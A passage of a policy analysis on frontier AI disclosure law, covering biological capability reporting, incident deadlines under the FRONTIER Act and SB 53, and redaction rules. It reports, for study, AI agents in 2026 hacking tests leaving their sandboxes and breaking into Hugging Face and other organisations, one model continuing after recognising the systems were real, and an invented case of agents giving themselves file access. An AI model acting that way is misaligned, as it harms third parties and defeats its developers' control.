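The precautionary approach dates from 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence.

Precautions can also hold back legitimate research. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable for research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos instead. If an assessment overstates the danger, scientists lose useful help while they wait for approval, so they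 have as much reason as the public to want the evidence behind these decisions.

The companies' labels are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" concerns novices and known threats, while CB-1 concerns people with some technical education and adds the potential for catastrophic damage. A federal rule could make each company say in plain words who its threshold is about, what those people are trying to do, and how much help would cross it. The rule would not have to impose a common scale.

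### What a biological entry should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already provides a detailed template for reporting chemical and biological tests. This reporting standard draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28-item checklist covers subjects from the threat a test addresses to disagreements over the results. The standard measures the quality of the report, not of the test, so a company can score well by describing a poor test honestly.

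STREAM's first version applies to exams like the Virology Capabilities Test and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. Its main headings work for both, however. Here is how Corvid could report its small trial of Tern 2 under seven headings based on them:

| Heading | Corvid's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat addressed | People with a basic science degree who try to produce a known pathogen |
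| Test design | Eight-week laboratory trial with harmless materials; success means completing all three core tasks |
| Comparison group | 20 people with Tern 2 and the internet, 20 with the internet only, assigned at random |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Refusals switched off; one day of training in the use of the model; no limit on questions |
| Result with uncertainty | 8 of 20 against 4 of 20; a rise of 20 points, 95% interval −8 to +48 |
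| Threshold fixed beforehand | A rise of ten points; Corvid treats it as crossed unless the whole interval is below ten |
| Safeguards tested | With filters on, outside testers got prohibited help in 2 of 50 attempts; Corvid closed both gaps and repeated the test |

The entry fits on half a page and contains nothing that would help an attacker. Because the interval extends above ten points, the entry also commits Corvid to treating Tern 2 as dangerous and releasing it only with safeguards, even though the trial was inconclusive.

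The effort heading matters more than it may seem. A model can do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because the testers prompted it poorly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong in an experiment. Even the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards occasionally refused or did poorly on a small share of biology tasks. Anthropic disclosed this and judged that it did not significantly affect its conclusions.

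Published reports have scored rather poorly against the full standard. Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly on one test, but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

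Much of this would be easy to fix. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one of the three reports met the item partly or fully, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. Google gave intervals for its virology score but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human comparison but no intervals. Adding experts' scores to Google's results showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test.

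None of the reports included an example test question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete account of what results would have changed the conclusion. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons too generally for readers to tell whether it tested memory or planning. One example question, with the pathogen's name removed, would have helped.

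All three scorers had also helped write STREAM, and the reports came out before the standard did, so these scores are a baseline rather than a final judgment. The scorers did give the companies a chance to object before the scores were final, and think reports have become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, which includes the rating scale and each expert's scores, supports that impression. But Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2 is about one of the items all three companies missed in 2025.

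The Under Secretary could put the seven headings from Corvid's table into the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks, or Congress could write them into the rules on model reports. Some entries will contain details too sensitive to publish. STREAM proposes that an independent body, such as a government testing centre, see the withheld part and confirm in the report that it supports the claim.

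### Whether the tests measure weapon-making

Sceptics object that none of this measures whether someone could make a real weapon. For an untrained person, skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The Active Site trial did test skill, but participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one process. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the 1990s, and its attempts at biological attacks still failed. If the main obstacles are practical ones like these, a model that answers virology questions very well may not help an attacker much.

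This is a strong argument against reading an exam score as a measure of danger, but a weaker one against testing in general, because someone who cannot complete the separate steps with a model's help is unlikely to complete the whole process. Failure on a partial test is therefore evidence of safety, provided the testers made a serious effort. A good report would include the caveat that success on such a test is ambiguous.

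The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from novices, who are not the only people to worry about. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several scientists and state-backed research groups had used Claude for potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Such people may already have the laboratories and practical skills that the novices lacked. Although the disclosure does not show that Claude made their work much easier, it shows that a trial limited to novices leaves out some of the users who matter. A company should therefore say which group its evidence covers.

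Trials also measure only average effects. A trial with 77 people in each group can estimate how much a model helps a typical novice, but the danger may come from one unusually capable and patient person in many thousands, and a trial large enough to reliably include such a person would be unaffordable. Having experts probe the model partly makes up for this, but the results depend on their opinion.

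The laboratory evidence is also getting old. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes more recent work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. That goes further than answering exam questions, but it doesn't show that a novice could succeed in the laboratory.

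A trial like Active Site's takes months to prepare, run and analyse, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after its report on Mythos 5.1. Requiring a new laboratory trial for every model would either stop releases or produce the small, uninformative trials described above. Anthropic already says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A workable rule would require quick tests and expert probing for every frontier model, and a large laboratory trial every year or two, perhaps shared among several companies. In each model report, the company would name the most recent trial it relies on and the models used in it, and state how much better the new model does on the quick tests.

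## Reporting incidents and the risks of models used inside the company

An incident report covers something that has already happened, rather than what a test suggests a model might do. Developers can't schedule incidents the way they schedule model reports, so Congress has to decide in advance what counts as an incident and how quickly developers must report one.

### How an incident duty works

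Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday an engineer at Corvid Labs, the invented company from earlier, sees in a log that the Tern 2 model has been using a supplier's server without permission. Corvid first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident", which triggers reporting under both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It then has to work out when the reporting period began, when the report is due, and who should receive it.

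Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the log is enough to establish that belief, Corvid must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so Corvid could argue that it was still investigating and had not yet discovered one. The federal wording is better because a company can have strong evidence for weeks before it is certain.

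The larger difference is in what triggers a report. Three of the four triggers in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) require harm, compared with one of the four in the FRONTIER Act.

| | California, SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, change to or theft of model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | Harm needed | Harm needed |
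| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the act must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
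| Normal recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Recipient in the 24-hour case | Whichever authority suits the incident | A law enforcement agency |

Both texts exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it, but this exclusion applies only to the deception trigger. New York's law also has a 72-hour deadline.

The report can be very short. Both texts require the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. California also requires "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Neither text requires the developer to explain the cause, name the people affected or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. The Under Secretary could add these requirements by regulation. Developers can amend a report as they learn more.

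The 24-hour rule in the federal bill has two flaws that matter for biology. The bill mentions only law enforcement, but if a model helped someone who was about to release a pathogen, a health department would need to know as soon as the police. The bill also makes the 24-hour rule an exception to the 72-hour rule, so a company could read it as excusing the most urgent incidents from any report to the Under Secretary. Congress could fix the second flaw by requiring both reports.

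A more serious gap concerns misuse. Suppose Corvid finds that a customer got past Tern 2's safeguards and obtained detailed help with a pathogen. The customer hasn't hurt anyone, and Corvid has no sign of an imminent attack. Nobody stole the weights, and the model neither escaped nor deceived Corvid. Neither text clearly requires a report, although bioweapons rules are meant to cover such cases. A fifth trigger would close the gap by requiring a report when a user obtains help that the developer's own framework treats as potentially catastrophic.

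### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced. Agents left their isolated test environments, moved through part of OpenAI's research network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, which no person had directed them to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

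Hugging Face discovered the breach of its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later. Its first account left many questions open, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University asked for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August.

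The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, grouped into three incidents, models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open while telling the models that they had none. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

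California's law reportedly didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons, that nobody was killed or injured and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The lack of deaths or injuries does rule out the loss-of-control trigger. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The deception trigger could therefore still apply if the agents tricked OpenAI to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI describes agents using unauthorised channels and evading controls, which may or may not amount to deceiving the company. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

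The FRONTIER Act would probably have required both companies to report, though the due dates depend on what "loss of control" means. According to Trahan's 19 November summary, her revised bill extends the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about. The full text has not been released yet, so the last column below is an estimate.

| Date in 2026 | Event | FRONTIER Act, July text | November revision |
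|---|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents; the company does not notice | No deadline yet | Clock may start, if Anthropic should have known |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent with internet access it should not have | Due in 72 hours if this is loss of control | Probably due at least as a near miss |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | Due 8 July if this is loss of control | Probably due at least as a near miss |
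| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers | No new deadline while OpenAI is unaware | Clock may start, if OpenAI should have known |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | No duty on Hugging Face as the victim | Same |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Due 23 July at the latest | Same, if not already due |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | | |
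| 23–24 July | Anthropic finds its three incidents | Due 26–27 July | Same, if not already due |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations | | |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | | |

If the reporting period had started on 20 July, the federal duty would have gained the government very little, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. California's 15-day deadline for incidents it does cover, counted from the same date, would have fallen on 4 August. A report about the events of late May would have reached the government more than five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and a report on 8 July would have reached it three days before they did.

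OpenAI says that the people who handled the July alert did not know what another team had seen in May. The July bill depends on what "a frontier developer learns", and courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their company. But OpenAI could answer that nobody had enough of the facts to form a reasonable belief. A "should have known" standard would make that answer much weaker. It would also remove the incentive the bill gives a company to postpone its deadline by not looking at its logs.

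The bill does not define "loss of control", and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) only repeats the phrase. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following instructions and believed the targets were part of an exercise. On that view, the models were never out of control. However, one model kept attacking after it recognised that the systems were real, while the newest stopped when it realised this. An official would find it hard to sort these cases by what each model believed. Congress could define loss of control as a model acting on systems or data that its developer did not authorise it to reach. All three incidents would then qualify, whatever the models believed.

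### The European inquiry

The European Union has enforcement powers over OpenAI and Anthropic that no American agency has. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the European Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

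By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies, and lawyers disagree about its reach. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption fits OpenAI's internal research model well, but is a weaker fit for any model already on sale at the time of the test. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", though the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and neither company planned to test its models on third parties' servers.

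If the act does apply, the companies would have had fairly short deadlines. Under the EU's code of practice, which both signed, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Congress should state that the duty to report incidents covers testing and research, to avoid the uncertainty in the European rules.

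### Models that stay inside the company

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face and one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents were never meant for customers. A company may keep its strongest model for internal use because it costs too much to run for millions of users, is too dangerous to release, or is more valuable for the company's own research projects than as a product. The company may also use it to train a smaller model that it can sell cheaply. Staff often use such models without the filters that customers get, and agents running on them may have access to the code that trains the next model.

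Developers have to publish a model report only when they release a model, so they never have to publish one for a model that stays internal. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state, while the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to agree to the change.

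Neither text specifies what a summary must contain. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, so a company that assessed nothing could argue that it has nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act requires a summary of "an assessment", which suggests that the company must carry one out. On the other hand, the federal bill leaves out a topic in California's list for safety frameworks, the management of risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. Corvid could satisfy the wording of both with two reassuring sentences, but a useful summary would look more like this:

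> About 400 staff use Tern 3, mainly for coding. Up to 2,000 copies run at once. They can edit our training code but cannot copy the weights. An automatic monitor checks 94% of their actions, and we will connect the remaining research cluster to it by August. The monitor flagged 61 unauthorised actions this quarter. Staff judged 58 harmless; in the other three, agents gave themselves access to files outside their task. We have removed that access and found no sign that they used it outside the company.

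An official can use these figures to ask why the research cluster lacks a monitor, or to compare the 61 flags with the previous quarter's number. The summary contains no trade secrets of much use to a competitor, but its details would help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep it confidential.

However, three months is a long time between summaries. OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May and entered Hugging Face 46 days later, about half a quarter. A summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned the warning signs, but only if its writers had known about them.

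Some proposals would have companies report during training as well. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have required quarterly notices of large training runs, planned or under way. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Officials learn from these notices that a large model is coming, but little about how it behaves. A stronger version would also require a report whenever an interim test result crosses a threshold in the developer's framework, whether or not the company plans a release. The events at OpenAI began in training runs, and the company later delayed some of its largest runs in response, so developers can face important safety decisions well before they have a product.

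The FRONTIER Act would miss some incidents during training because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose Corvid plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations on its next model, and the model escapes after 8 × 10^25. Corvid is already a frontier developer, but on a literal reading the escaped model is not yet a frontier model, so Corvid would not have to report the escape. SB 53 has the same problem. Counting the compute a developer intends to use would solve it.

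### What other industries have learned

A 1974 crash showed the American aviation industry the value of near-miss reports. On 1 December, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

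The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension if the violation did not involve a crime or accident and the pilot has no other recent violation. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

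Anonymity would work less well for AI companies because there are so few frontier developers that most readers could guess which one had lost control of a hacking model. But protection against punishment could still work. The FRONTIER Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating the reporting rules, so a company that reports 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million. Congress could keep that penalty for late reports and specify that a prompt report of a near miss will not itself lead to a fine, unless the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

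The nuclear industry shows why somebody also has to study the reports and pass on warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about the first event, but the operators in Pennsylvania had received no effective warning. After the accident, the commission created an office to analyse operating events.

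The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long set several deadlines for reporting incidents. A plant must notify the commission within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of various lesser events. It must then submit a written report on causes and corrective action within 60 days. An AI law could similarly require a few facts within 72 hours and a full explanation later. Sixty days seems feasible for the full explanation, since OpenAI's technical report came 36 days after its first disclosure.

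The AI escapes showed that one developer's disclosure can help another find incidents it missed. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents that had gone unnoticed since the spring. If OpenAI had reported the signs it saw in May and an agency had alerted other developers, Anthropic might have started almost two months sooner. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review each developer's report, but provides only for an anonymised annual summary to Congress and the president, starting by January 2028. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Annual summaries are too slow to warn other companies with the same weakness. The Under Secretary should have to alert other developers, ideally within days, without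 naming the company that reported the incident.

Cyber incident rules show how much work reporting can create for the office that receives the reports. A 2022 federal law requires critical infrastructure operators to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, nearly the same deadline as in the FRONTIER Act. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed the detailed rules in 2024, it expected them to cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years, or about 19,000 a year. The agency then missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rules. There are far fewer frontier developers, but a new office without an authorised budget could still fall behind.

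### Too many reports, or too few

Companies report trivial events when the rules are vague about what must be reported and the penalty for not reporting is high. After the EU's data protection rules took effect in May 2018, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting many data breaches, the British regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller concluded after talking to an official that the breach did not need reporting.

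An AI office could be overwhelmed by reports much faster, because developers run thousands of tests. If a near miss meant any attempt by a model to exceed its permissions, and this happened in 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, that company alone would have 1,410 events to report. Ten officials, each spending two days on a report, could handle about 1,100 a year. The office would see the problem in its records, as more of the reports led to no follow-up questions and serious reports waited longer to be read.

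Unreported incidents are harder to detect because a year without reports can mean either good safety or poor reporting. KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had none. Anthropic found three incidents in its review. If another company ran as many tests with the same underlying incident rate, and incidents occurred independently, it would have only about a 5% chance of having none. But Anthropic's incidents had a common cause, and a company that set up its tests correctly might well have had none. A report of zero incidents is therefore a reason to ask how the company looked for them, but not proof that it is hiding any.

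Officials could also compare developers' reports with incidents that they learn about from victims, employees and auditors. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, outsiders report ten, and four appear on both lists. Developers reported four of the ten that outsiders knew about, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 30 in total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

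The two lists together contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 would be missing from both. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. A dramatic break-in is more likely than other incidents to be on both, so the true number would probably be higher. The FRONTIER Act already lets members of the public submit incident reports confidentially, which would give the Under Secretary a second list.

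If the bill covered near misses, the government would be more likely to get too many reports to review, but leaving them out would encourage developers to keep quiet about them. Separate deadlines for serious incidents and near misses would ease this conflict. A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights or a model that reached outside systems, and would list contained near misses in a monthly log, with a line or two on each. If an event in the log looked serious, the Under Secretary could require a full report. Under this system, OpenAI would have logged its May observation by the end of June, even if nobody at the company had yet understood its importance.

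## Deciding what goes to the public and what only to the government

A monthly log of near misses would show an agency where a developer's defences are weak, but it would be just as useful to a hacker. Congress therefore has to decide who reads each report as well as what goes into it. Under the FRONTIER Act, safety frameworks and model reports are public, while incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks go to the Under Secretary in confidence. The developer decides what to redact from the public documents.

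### What publication gains and what it risks

People with no official role often find the mistakes in published documents. Reed and colleagues noticed from OpenAI's model report that the company had used an easier format of the virology test. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both its framework and its model report. A small government office would miss some of these problems and might prefer not to embarrass a company it works with every week.

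Public disclosure can create an information hazard, which is the risk that someone will use true information to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2011. A famous example came that same year, when two research teams found mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Health officials could use the results to watch for those mutations in wild viruses, but someone else could use them to design a weapon. In December, a federal advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and that only scientists with a legitimate need receive the methods and mutations. No workable system for sharing them privately existed. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full.

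A warning can be hazardous even if it describes no method. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A published report that named the pathogen an AI model helps with most would carry the same risk.

Corvid Labs, the invented company, reported that 8 of 20 novices succeeded with its model Tern 2 and 4 of 20 without it. These results are of no use to an attacker. The report leaves out the dangerous details, such as the step where people without the model got stuck or the questions that produced the most useful answers.

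American law has dealt with a similar problem at chemical plants, which must estimate how their worst accidental release would affect people nearby. When the Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these analyses online, the FBI warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets. In 1999 Congress restricted online access but let anyone read paper copies for up to ten plants a month in federal reading rooms. That limit lets residents look up nearby plants but would make ranking every plant in the country take years.

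### A division by reader

A workable division for AI would look like this:

| Information | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Public | Nobody can judge a result without them; a secret threshold, like the classified one for cyber abilities, prevents outside checks |
| Headline results: people or attempts, successes, interval, decision taken | Public | Scientists can check the claim, and the numbers contain no method |
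| General design of a test | Public | Readers need it to interpret the result |
| Exact tasks and questions | Agency's technical staff | Some are hazardous, and published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test |
| The steps towards a weapon where the model helps most | Cleared officials | They can compare the finding with intelligence about real groups |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Agency at once; public after repair | An open weakness helps attackers, while a repaired one helps other developers |
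| Incident details | Short account to the public once contained; logs and entry routes to the agency | Customers and victims need to know what happened, but not how to repeat it |
| Internal-use risks | Agency; yearly totals to the public | The details describe the company's defences and research |
| Model answers that amount to weapon instructions | Nobody outside the company gets a copy | A cleared official can read them on the company's premises |

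Delaying publication works well for safeguard weaknesses because the company can repair them in the meantime. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The danger from a fact about a pathogen can't be fixed this way, so the agency should not release such facts on a fixed schedule.

Federal law also leaves a gap in protecting the information in the row for cleared officials. It treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone writes it down, even in a private laboratory, but has no equivalent rule for biology. Officials therefore generally cannot classify a company's biological finding until the government controls the information. A disclosure law would have to set security rules for the company's own copy.

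### The 2024 proposal and what lawmakers adopted

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a more detailed scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). It divides information into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and measures against those risks and harms. Only the government would receive development and deployment details, such as those about training data and upcoming training runs. Information in the other two categories would also go to other developers and to independent experts who can keep it secure. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

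This division protects trade secrets better than it contains information hazards. In Kolt and colleagues' biology example, only the government would learn about a model's general skill in biology, because that counts as development information. Rivals and outside experts would still receive the results of tests on whether the model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. Rivals need to know when a model gains this ability, since their next model may have it too, but they rarely need the full evidence. The proposal partly allows for this by letting a company report dangerous abilities to only some agencies, and it suggests that specialist biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients of biological information.

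Lawmakers have since adopted parts of the scheme and gone further on publication. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all make frameworks and model reports public, but none gives rival developers or outside experts a right to see the confidential reports. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, a voluntary version of the reciprocity rule. The FRONTIER Act would not bring back the reports on planned training runs that President Biden's 2023 order required. The EU comes closest to the scheme on development details, because its AI Office can request technical documentation covering training data and compute.

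### The redaction rule in the FRONTIER Act

According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer may redact a publication to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". It may also do so to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It then has three duties:

- describe in the published version what kind of information is missing and why;
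- keep the redacted information for at least five years;
- send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

The last duty is a clear improvement on California's SB 53, which requires developers to keep the text they redact but doesn't require them to send it to the state. If officials have to ask for that text, they must first suspect a problem with the redaction.

But the permitted grounds for redaction are looser than California's. SB 53 allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect the listed interests, while the federal rule for model reports and frameworks doesn't include that word. "Risk-prevention mechanisms" is also a very broad category, because a safety framework largely describes such mechanisms. A company could cite this ground to redact its whole section on safeguards. The bill has better wording for reports by the outside verifiers of very large developers, which may be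 redacted only as far as "reasonably necessary". Congress could apply that wording to every document.

A developer may also delay publishing a model report if it releases the model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". It must give the Under Secretary the report by the time of that release, but need not publish it until it releases the model without such obligations. This makes sense for a model built for an intelligence agency, but the bill sets no time limit and does not define "security". If Corvid licensed a hacking model to 30 banks under such terms, it might never have to publish a report, even though theft of the model from any of the banks could affect everyone else. A one-year limit, which the Under Secretary could extend for a stated reason, would prevent indefinite delay.

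### How companies redact too much

Corvid's lawyers might turn the trial of Tern 2 into this:

> We ran a laboratory trial with (redacted) people. Those with the model succeeded (redacted) more often than those without it, against a threshold of (redacted). We judged the remaining risk acceptable. Redactions protect public safety.

None of the missing numbers would help anyone make a weapon, and they could have been removed without anyone at Corvid intending a cover-up. A lawyer could lose her job for letting one dangerous detail through, but nobody will complain if she removes ten harmless numbers. The security team and the press office then make their own cuts, and nobody has much reason to restore the numbers if they are also embarrassing.

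A careful reader can notice some of this without seeing the redacted text. The stated reason may not fit the redaction, since the number of people in a trial poses little threat to public safety. Corvid may have published the same figure for its previous model, or a rival may publish it routinely. The pattern of redactions can also be revealing. Suppose a report has 40 test results, ten of them unfavourable, and the company redacts 11. If the redactions were unrelated to how the tests came out, about three of them would fall on unfavourable results. If eight do, the company may be hiding bad news, though the results that look worst for a company are also the most likely to contain hazardous information. An official with the unredacted copy can settle the question by reading those eight.

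The bill gives the Under Secretary only a limited role in reviewing redactions. The attorney general or a participating state attorney general can have the Under Secretary review a redaction in a verifier's report within 30 days. There is no such procedure for model reports and frameworks, although the Under Secretary may set standards for the reasons companies give for redacting them. Scientists and journalists cannot request a review of any document. Congress could extend the review to all published documents and let outsiders request it. It could also list items a company may never redact, starting with the threshold, the number of people or attempts, the result and the decision.

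### Records requests and a store of secrets

Confidential reports can still become public through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. The FRONTIER Act exempts the material that the Under Secretary receives under its section on outside verification. The exemption does not mention incident reports, internal-use summaries or the unredacted copies of model reports, which come under a different section. A separate rule limits access inside the government to people with a "specific need to know", but only for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The unredacted model report, the document most likely to contain hazardous biology, has neither protection, probably because of an oversight.

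FOIA's general exemptions would fill some of the gap. They cover classified information and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read the commercial exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A company's private test protocol would probably qualify, but an account of a model breaking into a third party's server is harder to describe as commercial. Congress expressly exempted cyber incident reports in the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, and California did the same for its AI incident reports, so an express exemption here would not be unusual.

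A blanket exemption would also protect the agency from criticism. If the Under Secretary received a warning in May and ignored it until July, journalists could not obtain the record that proved it. Congress could exempt the contents of reports while requiring the office to publish how many it received, how long it took to review them and how often it overruled a redaction.

Theft of the reports is a greater worry than journalists obtaining them. The Congressional Research Service has raised this risk, and the government's security record is not reassuring. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email of the commerce secretary, whose department would hold the AI reports. In January 2024 intruders broke into a federal system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found no evidence that they had taken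 anything, but it could not rule out that they had seen the files.

The bill would also increase the number of copies, because any state attorney general may opt in to receive the incident and internal-use reports. If all 50 did, 51 offices would hold them. Even if each office had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 40%. State officials need some of this information to enforce the law, but most could work from a short notice and read the full report on a federal system. The most hazardous biological information should stay at the company, where cleared officials can inspect it and record their conclusion.

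### Constitutional limits on compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish a statement compels it to speak, so the First Amendment applies. Whether the law survives depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

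The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the ad to disclose those costs because the disclosure was "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since applied this test to health and safety disclosures.

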